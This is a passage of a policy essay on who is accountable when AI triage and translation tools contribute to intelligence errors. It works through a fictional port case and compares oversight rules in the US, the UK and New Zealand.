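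The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that the wrong person will get the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the people who built it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the dark light to mean that it had closed. Many accounts of the accident stressed operator error.

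An analyst with a triage filter is in a similar position, because she can easily assume that no alert means nothing important has arrived. ICD 505 addresses Matthias's worry by requiring that somebody on the staff always be accountable, but it does little about Elish's. Unless an agency decides otherwise in advance, an inquiry is likely to start with the analyst who wrote the report, and it may stop there.

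Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take a position between these two. They argue that a machine filling a human role takes over only the functions of that role. A program can rank the day's intercepts as a junior officer once did, but it can't be ashamed of a bad ranking, apologise for it or lose its job. Responsibility therefore has to go to other people, and Wood and Rebera want institutions to plan explicitly who will take it on.

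They also deny that putting a person "in the loop" is enough. That person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step or react in time, and may trust the machine too much. Their remedy is good judgement, which comes from experience and character and which no rulebook can fully capture. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who notices small signs that something is wrong. They say people shouldn't use an opaque system unless it clearly improves results or saves effort, and the level of command above should withhold it from anyone who lacks the judgement to use it responsibly.

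Wood and Rebera are right that a machine can't answer for anything, but that doesn't mean some human always deserves the blame. Matthias could accept everything they say about machines and still insist that nobody foresaw a particular error. Their claim that responsibility never disappears is more convincing as advice to assign duties before anything goes wrong. The animal handler is also a poor model for triage, because a handler sees how the animal behaves, while an analyst doesn't see what a filter discards. She might use one for twenty years and learn very little about what it leaves out. Wood and Rebera write mainly about the military, where some uses of AI give operators quicker feedback, and they acknowledge that developers may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it.

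### Does an analyst reviewing machine triage meet the conditions?

Suppose one of the 2,940 items that the filter hides from the port analyst would have changed her conclusion. She knows that filters miss things, but she doesn't know that this one missed something today. Unless somebody has measured its recall, she also doesn't know how often it misses relevant items.

She also has little control. She can read the sixty items carefully, but someone else sets the threshold, and she may not have access to the discarded items. The directive lets her reject a machine's findings, but that doesn't help with items that never reach her. If she refused to use the filter, she would have to read all three thousand items in a day.

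It would therefore be unfair to blame her for that omission, but she is still responsible for some of what she does with the filter. If she ignored a warning from the tool's owner that it handles one dialect badly, she had the knowledge she needed. If she could have searched the discarded items in five minutes and never did, she had some control too. She can always write in the report that her conclusion rests on filtered material.

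Translation is different, because the analyst has the English sentence in front of her and knows that a machine wrote it. If a linguist is available, she can have the translation checked before she quotes it. The same analyst can therefore deserve blame for one machine error in a report and none for another.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) reviews the literature on how opaque systems affect accountability. One study it discusses says that an analyst must be able to use a machine's assessments productively, recognise the limits of its data and methods, and find other sources to cover its blind spots. Another warns that analysts need to trust their tools if they are to defend an assessment that powerful people dislike. An analyst who can say only that the software flagged a shipment will probably soon give in to a minister who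 wants a different answer.

All this checking could use up the time that automation was supposed to save. Blanchard and Taddeo reply that third parties can do some of the oversight. That seems right for recall, which no analyst can measure while doing her own work. But then the people who test the system have some of the knowledge needed to assign blame fairly, so they should bear some of the responsibility too.

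### A wrong warning

In a fictional case, an intelligence agency's collection system records a harbourmaster on a Thursday evening telling a ship's pilot that the navy will close the strait on Saturday night "for the drill". In his dialect the word for a drill can also mean an operation, and the agency's translation software renders the phrase as "for the operation". Two weeks earlier, the port authority had published a notice to shipping about a live-fire exercise that night. The agency collected the notice, but its triage filter scored it 0.62 and shows analysts only items that score 0.70 or more.

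On Friday the analyst reads the English text of the call and finds a satellite image of missile boats taking on fuel. Her agency requires a linguist to confirm any translation that supports a key judgement. The report is due in forty minutes and the duty linguist is free to check the sentence in ten, but the analyst doesn't call. She writes that the navy will probably close the strait by force on Saturday. Her reviewer approves the report. The government sends a frigate, which crosses a fishing ground at high speed in the dark, hits a boat and kills two people. On Saturday night the navy fires at floating targets and goes back to port.

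| Who | Duty | What happened | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Use each tool for its approved purpose and get the required checks | She relied on the English text and didn't call the linguist | Log of the files she opened, the linguist's call list, earlier drafts |
| Reviewer | Check the evidence for the key judgement and hold the report if a check is missing | He saw the tag "unconfirmed machine translation" and approved the report | Review form, with what he saw and for how long |
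| Tool owner, who runs the filter and translator | Measure errors after every change and warn users about known weaknesses | In May she raised the filter's threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 because analysts complained about false alarms, and she didn't measure recall afterwards | The notice's score, change log, test results |
| Procuring official | Buy tools that someone has tested on the agency's kind of material, and secure the right to hear about changes | He accepted tests on news articles and asked for none on telephone calls | Written requirements, acceptance tests, contract |
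| Vendor | Disclose known weaknesses | Its tests of the latest version had shown that it confused the two meanings, but its release notes left this out | Its test results, release notes, messages to the agency |
| Agency head | Provide enough staff and time for the checks, and act on audits | In April he read an audit showing that analysts skipped the linguist in a third of cases, and he changed nothing | The audit, his reply, decisions on staffing and deadlines |

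The analyst deserves some blame for the translation. She knew the rule, could have called the linguist and had time to do so. The reviewer deserves some too, for much the same reasons. But the audit shows that skipping the check had become common, and the agency head knew it. If he disciplines the analyst and leaves the deadlines alone, he is making her take blame that is partly his.

She deserves no blame for missing the notice. It scored high enough to have reached her under the 0.60 threshold used before May. The tool owner's decision to raise the threshold was defensible, but she made a mistake in not measuring what the filter missed as a result. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which 91 per cent of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data drifted away from their training data, so the tool owner would have needed to keep measuring even if she had changed nothing.

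Either the linguist or the notice alone would probably have stopped the warning, so an inquiry can only ask whether each person or organisation met their own duties. It can't divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 per cent, such as 60 for the translation and 40 for the filter. Six people or organisations failed in this case, and none of them can use the others' failures as an excuse.

Changing a single fact can move much of the blame:

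- If the agency head had abolished the linguists' Friday shift, the analyst would have had no way to confirm the sentence. Her remaining duty would have been to tell readers that it was unconfirmed.
- If the vendor had disclosed the weakness and the tool owner had not passed it on, most of the vendor's blame would shift to her.
- If the notice had scored 0.55, it would have been below the old threshold too, so the change in May would have made no difference to this report. Failing to measure recall would still be a fault, but not one that contributed to the deaths.

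A true responsibility gap would arise only if everyone had done their duty. Suppose the vendor and the agency had tested the translator thoroughly, and the linguist had made the same mistake as the machine because the recording was ambiguous. Suppose also that the filter had missed the notice despite excellent measured recall. Then perhaps nobody would deserve blame, just as perhaps nobody does when a carefully vetted human source lies. The agency would still owe the families an explanation and compensation, and the agency head is the obvious person to provide them, since he has the authority.

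On this view, much of the apparent responsibility gap in today's triage and translation arises because nobody assigned the duties or kept the records. Matthias's argument applies better to the self-revising agents that worry Davidovic, because testers may be unable to predict what such an agent will do, and reviewers may be unable to work out what it has done. It would then be fairer to examine the decision to rely on the agent for warnings, and whoever made it.

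### Records that would settle it

An inquiry needs the records in the table to exist before anything goes wrong. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece on rebuilding the intelligence cycle suggests attaching to each item its source, the system action that brought it to an analyst, and the analyst's decisions about it. It also recommends preserving each judgement exactly as the analyst made it, so that nobody can soften it later.

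That would settle most questions about the harbourmaster's call, but it would not help with the notice to shipping, because the system never brought the notice to an analyst. An agency also has to keep the score and date of each item its filter hides, and the threshold in force each day. These records take up very little storage. Without them, an inquiry could establish that the filter missed the notice but not that the change in May was the reason.

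A model's account of why it produced an output is unreliable, so the inquiry should run the same version of the translation model on the same recording again, perhaps fifty times, and count how often it mistakenly writes "operation". The inquiry can do this only if the agency has kept the old version or can get it back from the vendor.

NGA accredits AI models against a standard evaluation framework and asks everyone who completes its responsible-AI training to sign a pledge. The accreditation file could show what a tool's owner knew about the tool's weaknesses. The pledge is weaker evidence, because it shows that an analyst knew the general rules but not that she had the time or information to follow them in a particular case. An agency could also use signed pledges to shift blame to the people with the least control.

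ICD 505 places its duties on agencies, so in practice a vendor's duties depend largely on its contract. The U.S. Code gives procuring officials some support by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for acquiring and using AI. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, these policies must set performance goals that also apply to outside suppliers' tools and include rules for documenting those tools. In the fictional case, the official could have insisted on tests with telephone calls and a right to see the vendor's own results. Without those terms, the agency has little to enforce, even if the contract makes general statements about trustworthy AI.

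### How readers find out

A policymaker can question a machine's part in a report only if she knows about it. The most specific American rules are in a sourcing standard, ICS 206-01, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024. It covers public and commercially available information and includes instructions for citing classification models and generative AI, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk reports that it applies to several kinds of report, including all-source products.

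Pangea Research notes in a guide to the standard that the 2017 version didn't mention AI. The new version requires enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. According to the guide, a generative model's summary depends on the model's version, the prompt's wording and any background instructions. An image-recognition result depends on the model's training data, its accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst chose. If a commercial provider isn't the original source of the data, the citation should also give the data's creator or owner, where it is hosted and what the provider changed.

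Suppose the port analyst had found the notice to shipping through a commercial service that translated it automatically. In her citation she would name the service, identify the port authority as the original source and mention the translation. But the standard doesn't cover the harbourmaster's call, because a secretly recorded call is neither public nor for sale. The most detailed rules on citing AI therefore don't apply to the translation that went wrong. The general sourcing directive does apply to the call, so the source descriptor should mention that nobody has confirmed the machine translation. In that directive, ODNI also tells agencies to report new kinds of source that don't fit the normal endnote, so that officials can consider further guidance.

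A stricter rule would have analysts separate the machine's contributions from their own throughout a report and describe the prompts they used. That works well for a translated sentence or a summary in a box. It is harder to apply when an analyst asks a model to criticise her draft and then rewrites two paragraphs, or when a model's headings shaped her thinking but none of its words appear in the text. She can't mark that kind of influence sentence by sentence, though she could describe it in a short note on method.

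The best public evidence on how senior readers react to AI in intelligence comes from Hughes and colleagues. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials. They also ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior British officials received fictitious results from a plausible machine-learning classifier.

The officials examined the classifier's results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They were readier to believe that a machine had identified an event than that it had worked out the cause, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. They thought the AI's findings justified further investigation but not high-stakes action. The officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and the others dropped out of parts of it. One official said afterwards that they had known too little about AI to decide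 with confidence. The exercise was small, the participants knew that researchers were watching, and officials have had more than two years since then to get used to AI.

Hughes and colleagues recommend disclosure in layers. The report itself should make sense to readers without technical knowledge, and details of the system's performance should be available on request, for example in an annex. The analyst would reduce several measures of the system's performance to two, its accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would inform the report's normal statements of likelihood and confidence.

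A single rating suits a busy minister, but it can leave out the most useful fact. In the case of the wrong warning, the translator might have had a good average score even though one crucial sentence was ambiguous, and that score would not have covered what the filter discarded. The minister would have learned more from one sentence: "This judgement rests mainly on a machine translation that no linguist has checked." She could then have asked for the check, which would have taken ten minutes.

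### Do labels soon stop meaning anything?

If agencies label every report that used AI, almost every report will soon carry a label, because almost all will depend on machine search, transcription or translation at some stage. Readers will then presumably stop noticing the labels. Hughes and colleagues agree that not every use needs a label, and add that details about a minor tool can overload readers or lead them to give its results too much weight.

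Invented numbers can illustrate the objection. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 reports a year and 40 contain a serious error. The label "AI contributed to this report" appears on 980 of the reports, including all 40 with errors. A policymaker's staff have time to question 50 reports. If they choose 50 at random from those with the label, they will find about two of the errors, the same as without any label. Now suppose a narrower label, "depends on an unconfirmed machine translation", appears on 50 reports, ten of which contain errors. If the staff question those 50, they will find all ten.

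Public studies of how officials respond to such labels over months or years are hard to find, so the claim that readers stop noticing them is still a prediction. The prediction is plausible, given the trial in which general warnings about ChatGPT's mistakes failed. But the objection applies most to blanket labels, and NGA's label is more specific. Breaking Defense compares it to the nutritional information on a package. A commander who sees that a machine interpreted the picture can ask for a human to look at it, but she probably doesn't need to do anything if a machine only sent the picture out.

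Blanket labels have one good use, in metadata that software reads. If the vendor admits in July that its translator confuses drills with operations, the agency will want to find every report that relied on that version, even those in which the translation seemed unimportant, and it can do that only if it has tagged them all. The printed report can include much less. A reasonable test for including a label there is whether an error by the machine could change a key judgement. The translation used in the mistaken warning meets that test, but a spelling check doesn't.

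Triage is a harder case, because a missed item could change any judgement, and a note on every report would soon become another blanket label. An agency could instead give readers each filter's measured recall every quarter, and mention the filter in a report only when a conclusion depends on the absence of evidence, such as a statement that nothing suggests an exercise.

Analysts have reasons to disclose too little about their use of AI. The officials in the British exercise were more sceptical of AI than of other sources, so an analyst who mentions a machine may weaken her own report. She may also feel that a check she skipped is nobody else's business. The security exception in ICD 505 gives her agency a respectable reason to leave the note out. NGA's automatic labels partly avoid this problem. Other agencies could generate labels from the logs they need for inquiries. The words "no linguist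 has checked this translation" would then appear automatically and stay until a linguist signs in and confirms the translation.

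## Can courts, legislatures and inspectors check what the machines do?

A minister can use labels and logs to see how a machine contributed to a report, but the agency that made the mistake also keeps the logs. Judges, legislators and inspectors are supposed to provide an outside check, and they need four things to do it. An inspector who wants to know whether the port analyst's triage filter is good enough has to know that the filter exists. She needs its records, including past thresholds, the scores of hidden items and any test results. She needs enough technical skill to notice that a test on news articles shows little about how the filter handles telephone calls. She also needs the power to make the agency stop using the filter, or at least to make it explain itself to somebody who can stop it.

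Secrecy makes all four harder to get. Overseers mostly learn about a classified tool when the agency tells them. The court that supervises Section 702 surveillance learned from the government's lawyers that an FBI filter had been running uncounted searches. A vendor may hold the test results, or the agency may never have produced any. Few AI specialists have a security clearance, and many who do presumably work for the agencies or their suppliers. Courts usually wait for somebody to bring a case, and the freight agent will never learn that a filter put his call at the top of a pile. Inspectors general are better placed because they work inside the agencies and can start an inquiry themselves, as the Pentagon's and NGA's did with Maven in 2024.

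### What the 2024 framework required

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a companion, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework applied to AI in national security systems, which include the networks that carry intelligence. It banned some uses and labelled others "high-impact".

The framework banned using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. It also banned issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks to national security, civil liberties, privacy or safety. Some listed activities were presumed to be high-impact, including classifying somebody as a known or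 suspected terrorist and using AI as the sole means of producing and issuing finished intelligence.

For each high-impact use, an agency had to:

- write a risk and impact assessment showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and drop the idea if the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks
- test the system in realistic conditions
- have people who hadn't developed the system evaluate it, as far as practicable
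- train the operators in its limits and expected failures, and take steps against automation bias
- keep monitoring it, with periodic human reviews

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for one system for up to a year at a time, after giving written reasons. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. A waiver could not permit any of the banned uses.

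Outsiders would have seen little of this. Agencies had to list their high-impact uses every year, but the list went to the national security adviser. The public was due to get the number of waivers, any categories that departments added to the lists, and unclassified versions of some internal reports. Congress would have seen more, because the framework required civil liberties officers to include every waiver in reports they must send to Congress under a 2007 law. A footnote ruled out any right enforceable in court.

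The framework was in force when the CIA announced its "autonomous" report in April 2026. If the agency issued that report as finished intelligence with no human contribution, the framework required a warning to readers and all the practices above. NGA's "machine-generated" label looks like that kind of warning. But the two provisions applied only where the words "solely" and "sole" were met, so an agency could have argued that neither covered a report in which an analyst had rewritten one paragraph.

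### The administration's case for starting again

President Trump replaced these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. Agencies had been required to follow the framework's minimum practices for only about 13 months.

The administration gives three main reasons. First, it argues that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while rival states deployed AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Second, it says those governments let agencies become dangerously dependent on single vendors. NSPM-11 therefore requires agencies to buy from several companies and to make sure that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Third, it argues that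 public trust rests on the chain of command, which runs from voters through the president to the officers who do the work. In a fact sheet, the White House adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". It doesn't identify them, but it may mean passages such as the framework's instruction that chief AI officers promote equity and inclusion.

Neither document names a tool that the old rules delayed. The CIA reported more than 300 AI projects for 2025, when the framework was in force, and the Pentagon signed agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May 2026, a month before the change. The rules didn't stop agencies from experimenting or from using several vendors. They may still have slowed agencies down, because each change of model might mean repeating much of the assessment and testing, and few people can do that work well.

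NSPM-11 also extends mandatory testing to routine tools. It requires agencies to test all the AI they adopt and to ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, whereas the framework required testing only for high-impact uses. Commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for keeping AI use within the law and civil liberties. The memorandum doesn't specify how reliable a system must be, or who outside the agency would find out if a system wasn't reliable. It gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. Like the framework, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

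### EPIC's objections

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, responded within four days. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights because it tells agencies to respect them without explaining how. The new memorandum has no equivalent to the old framework's concrete steps, which included banned uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices.

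EPIC also objects that the memorandum's wording on privacy refers to laws protecting "American citizens", when constitutional rights and privacy laws also protect many non-citizens in the United States. EPIC is right about the law, but the phrase can't by itself take away a permanent resident's rights, because the memorandum has to operate within existing law. The likelier danger is that people will misapply the phrase. For example, an engineer who builds a privacy filter from it might protect only citizens.

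EPIC's case on the first objection has become stronger since June. The administration could fairly reply then that it had ordered a new policy within 90 days and that the policy would include the steps. Six months later, no policy has been made public.

The two sides differ most over whether a chain of command is enough. It identifies who must answer for a system, but an inspector also needs a standard to hold that person to. Under the framework, she could ask for the risk assessment of a high-impact tool, and an agency without one had broken a rule. With NSPM-11 alone, she would have to argue that the tool wasn't "reliable", and the agency head could simply disagree. But EPIC's contrast makes the old rules look stronger than they were. The framework also left the executive branch to supervise itself, and an agency that ignored it risked little more than White House disapproval.

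Other readers were more favourable. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a more "custodial" approach. Klare and EPIC could both be right, because Klare compares the memorandum with the free hand the administration had earlier given technology companies, while EPIC compares it with Biden's memorandum.

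In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials assess the memo for the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change in the policy itself. But he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out, since accountability works only if those in charge respect other institutions. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, is more positive about building testing and accountability into contracts. He thinks the executive shouldn't decide alone what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance, however, and wants Congress to write the limits into law.

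### Six months later

The new governance policy was due by 3 September 2026. NSPM-11 assigned it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, which mainly deals with cybersecurity. The policy must include reporting requirements and follow the civilian rules where appropriate. OMB's director set out the civilian rules in Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

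By early December there was no public sign of the policy. It may be late, or officials may have issued it without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so some of the new rules would be secret in any case. Outsiders can't tell whether a rule is late or secret, so they can't know what the government now requires of a translation tool or a triage filter.

At the end of July, ODNI's text of ICD 505, the intelligence community's directive on AI, still relied on the rescinded documents. Its stated purpose is to advance their goals, it requires impact assessments "consistent with" them, and it makes their banned uses and minimum practices the core of the community's system for managing AI risk. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, still listed the directive in July with its original date of January 2025, and no revision seems to have appeared since.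 The community's *AI Ethics* page also still carried the old framework that month.

Lawyers could read this in two ways. ODNI may have made the restrictions part of its own directive by referring to them, in which case they bind the agencies until ODNI changes the directive. Or the directive may now refer to restrictions that no longer have any force, or ICD 505 may even be "associated guidance" that the president has rescinded. No public document settles the question. Under NSPM-11, agencies must update their policies after the new guidance comes out, so a delay in the guidance also delays the revision of ICD 505. In April, ODNI had already noted on its list of *Intelligence Community Directives* that all such policies were under review.

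In October the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, took on another AI assignment as head of a White House task force that has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. This may put him in a good position to get ICD 505 revised, but he also leads the agencies whose use of AI it regulates.

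A Department of Homeland Security directive on the department's own use of AI, which took effect in September, shows how much a waiver clause can matter. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that it keeps a ban on improper large-scale surveillance but lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress and no end date. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, though Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects any competent officer to find a way round that. The directive is separate from the missing national security policy, and there is no evidence that the policy will copy the clause. But the 2024 framework limited how long waivers could last, required them to be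 reported and did not let them override its bans, so readers of the new national security policy should check its waiver clause first.

### One filter under both sets of rules

The port analyst's triage filter shows what the change means for a routine tool.

| Question | October 2024 to June 2026 | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the filter high-impact? | Probably not, because it ranks documents and decides nothing about a person | NSPM-11 has no such category |
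| Must the agency assess its risks first? | The framework only encouraged it; ICD 505 required assessments consistent with the framework | ICD 505 still requires them, but refers to a rescinded document |
| Must the agency test it? | ICD 505 required testing for unexpected changes in performance | The same, plus NSPM-11's general duty to test |
| Who can find it on a list? | Staff across the intelligence community, in its registry of models, unless the entry is exempt; the White House list left it out | The same staff |
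| Can the public find it on a list? | No | No |
| Can anyone sue over a breach of these rules? | No | No |

The formal rules for this filter have barely changed. Its main safeguards always came from ICD 505, whose rules on the registry, audits and testing don't depend on the framework. The public has no list to consult because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems or within the intelligence community from the inventories that other agencies compile.

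The change would be much larger if the agency ran the same filter on travellers' messages and used its scores to classify people as terrorist suspects. The framework would have presumed that use to be high-impact, so the agency would have needed a risk assessment, realistic tests, an independent evaluation and an entry on the White House list. Whether the agency must still do most of them depends on which reading of ICD 505 is correct.

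### Britain: oversight of powers

British oversight focuses on what an agency may do to people, whatever software it uses. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 regulates interception, bulk collection of data and other covert techniques. A minister and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must both approve the most intrusive warrants. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, runs the office (IPCO) that inspects how agencies use these powers. People who believe an agency has spied on them unlawfully can complain to a special tribunal.

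The Act also requires a Technology Advisory Panel to give the Commissioner technical advice. Computer Weekly describes a panel of six academics, former spies and technical specialists, led by the computer scientist Muffy Calder. The panel makes no decisions and its advice can't constrain the Judicial Commissioners, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*. IPCO adds that the advice doesn't represent IPCO policy and that much of it is too sensitive to publish.

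In April 2025 the panel published an aid for judging whether using an AI model is proportionate. UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* summarises its questions, which follow a model through four stages. At the concept stage, an agency asks whether AI is necessary and appropriate for the purpose, what biases the model might have, and how the agency will retrain and test it. During development, the agency asks how sensitive the data is, how much there is, whether its integrity is sound, and how much of it people will inspect. The last two stages cover running the model and what the agency does with the output, which IPCO calls "exploitation of results". An agency planning the port filter would have to think about retraining before it bought anything, which the tool owner in the wrong-warning case never did.

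The aid builds on Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), a study of how automated analysis intrudes on privacy, and on the panel's *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022), which list factors that affect intrusion but leave decision-makers free to depart from them ("guidelines not tramlines"). The new aid is also optional, and IPCO (2025) makes clear that it doesn't replace the Act's legal test of proportionality.

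In the same update, the office says its interest in AI is specifically about investigatory powers, particularly where AI affects privacy or widens surveillance. That covers a filter that reads intercepts, but mostly not a program that checks endnotes or drafts a key judgement. Even with the filter, the legal question is whether the agency intrudes more than it should, and missing the harbourmaster's call doesn't intrude on anyone. British oversight therefore seems better suited to catching a tool that reads too much than one that makes mistakes.

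IPCO can get secret findings to people who can act on them. In July 2026 it finished an investigation into a case known as Agent X, which wasn't about AI. The prime minister, the home secretary, the High Court and the head of the complaints tribunal received the full report, and the public got an open version, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*. IPCO could report a serious failure in an automated system the same way.

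### Privacy International's complaint

On 3 November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, its research on AI in British intelligence. The group concludes that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". It thinks they are likely using it to summarise, translate, pick out key information from large stores of data, analyse sentiment and profile people.

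Privacy International argues that the agencies can claim exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, which should fill the gap, is inadequate for AI. It wants stronger safeguards and outright bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making. Neither the government nor the Commissioner seems to have replied publicly.

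The legal part of the argument is more solid because anyone can read the statutes. The claims about use are inferences from leaked documents, procurement notices, official statements and what other countries do, and the group acknowledges relying on assumptions. That isn't enough to show how many guardrails exist inside the agencies, where the panel's classified advice might be having considerable effect. But the group has studied surveillance for years and still had to guess whether British agencies use AI for translation. This suggests that the public is badly placed to meet at least the first of the inspector's needs, knowing that a system exists.

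### New Zealand: a review of AI itself

New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) conducted a review devoted to AI. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) is the public summary of his findings on how the country's security service and its signals intelligence agency use AI or plan to. The first part of the review, *Global AI frameworks and regulation* (IGIS), covered AI rules in New Zealand and abroad, public information about how intelligence agencies use the technology, and the difficulties of overseeing it.

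This design deals with two of the four needs. Because the subject was AI, the inspector could ask for a list of systems without waiting for a complaint or a warrant to reveal one. His office studied the field before it examined the agencies, which is a sensible way for a small body to acquire technical skill. Because the design included planned uses, he could also raise problems before an agency had committed money to a tool.

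The review was in the Inspector-General's work programme for 2023/24, but the summary of its second part did not come out until June 2026. By then, any model the agencies were using at the start was probably obsolete. The Inspector-General can see the agencies' records but can only recommend changes, and ministers and agency heads decide whether to make them.

### Do routine tools escape because they count as low-risk?

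The American framework made its safeguards compulsory only for high-impact uses, and British oversight concentrates on intrusion. Congress has put some duties into statute, which a president can't rescind by memorandum, but these also focus on higher-risk uses. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the intelligence community's chief AI officer sets "risk-based" testing standards, which normally means less testing where the risk looks low.

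Britain made a comparable choice about data in 2024, when Parliament passed a version of a proposal for lighter rules on large personal datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Anderson (2023) had examined the proposal in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. These large datasets are useful for training models, so both the data used to train a tool and the work it then does can get less scrutiny.

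Agencies have good reasons to sort tools by risk. An inspector with a staff of ten can't examine every spelling checker, and listing them all would make the important systems harder to find. But agencies judge risk one use at a time, while a routine tool's errors add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watch-list tool makes 500 recommendations a year and 2 per cent are seriously wrong. That is ten errors, each affecting a person who might complain. Suppose also that forty teams use the port filter, and that it hides 2,940 items a day from each team, 250 days a year. If only one hidden item in a million would have changed a key judgement, the filter still causes about 29 such omissions a year, and nobody complains about them.

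A tool can also move into riskier work without anyone changing its label. An agency might approve a translation tool for gists, only for analysts to be quoting its output in reports two years later. Bowman raises the same concern about sharing at Homeland Security, where one office may adopt a model that another office reviewed for a different purpose. NSPM-11 encourages this kind of reuse by ordering shared exchanges of data and models across the national security agencies. Sharing saves money and may spread good tools quickly, but the privacy and accuracy checks for the first use don't necessarily hold for the second.

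An overseer could deal with much of this by sampling. ICD 505's registry should contain every model, including routine ones. If it lists 300 tools as low-risk and 30 of them no longer deserve the label, an inspector who picks 30 tools at random has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would ask who uses each tool's output now and compare the answer with the use the agency originally approved. A legislature could require such a sample every year without anyone having to publish the names of the systems.

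## How do agencies build and keep expertise?

An agency needs someone in-house who can tell an inspector how well the port filter works. That person needs different knowledge from the analyst who reads the port call or the linguist who checks its translation.

The analyst has to know her subject. She saw that pier fourteen mattered because she knew it could bear a heavy crane. She had learned that over years of reading about the port, mostly in unremarkable items. Courses can teach a language or a region's history, but analysts learn much of the rest by reading raw material and having colleagues correct their drafts.

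The linguist has to know how the particular tool she uses fails. If she compares a hundred machine transcripts with their recordings, she will notice that the program drops "not" on noisy lines. She won't learn this from a general course on language models, and the vendor may not know it.

The agency also needs people who can test and buy tools. They have to draw a fair sample, work out whether a difference between two products could be chance, and write a contract that requires the supplier to tell the agency about changes. Universities and companies teach most of these skills, so the agency can recruit people who have them if it can pay enough and get the recruits cleared. It can't recruit for the knowledge an analyst gains from two years of listening to the harbourmaster, so it has to develop that in-house.

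### The work that trained the experts

New analysts and linguists traditionally start with routine reading, tagging and translating, but machines are now taking over much of this work. The people who check the machines' output today learned to spot errors by doing the work themselves. It's unclear how their successors will learn this skill if they only ever check output.

Plans for the future workforce tend to leave out how new officers would acquire the subject knowledge they need to check AI output. In the first phase of the scheme that Grunspan and colleagues propose for American intelligence, officers move from processing data by hand to overseeing AI systems and verifying their output. The scheme lists the skills they will need, including managing AI tools, interpreting complex outputs, judgement and ethics, but doesn't explain how a new officer would acquire subject knowledge. An officer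 has to know the dialect and something about ports to recognise that "delegation" should be "consignment".

An agency may not notice the problem for a long time, because the savings are immediate and experienced staff stay for another ten or twenty years. Statistics on AI use won't reveal it either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data mostly show people using skills they already have and give little evidence of whether newcomers are developing any. The paper calls this the "stock–formation gap", but does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

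Some routine work teaches analysts little. A new analyst learns what normal traffic looks like from the first few hundred shipping notices she reads, but she probably learns nothing from the ten-thousandth. So how much expertise an agency loses through automation depends on which work it automates and what its junior analysts do instead.

### What happened to doctors when the AI was switched off

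The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without it, some from the three months before its introduction and the rest from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

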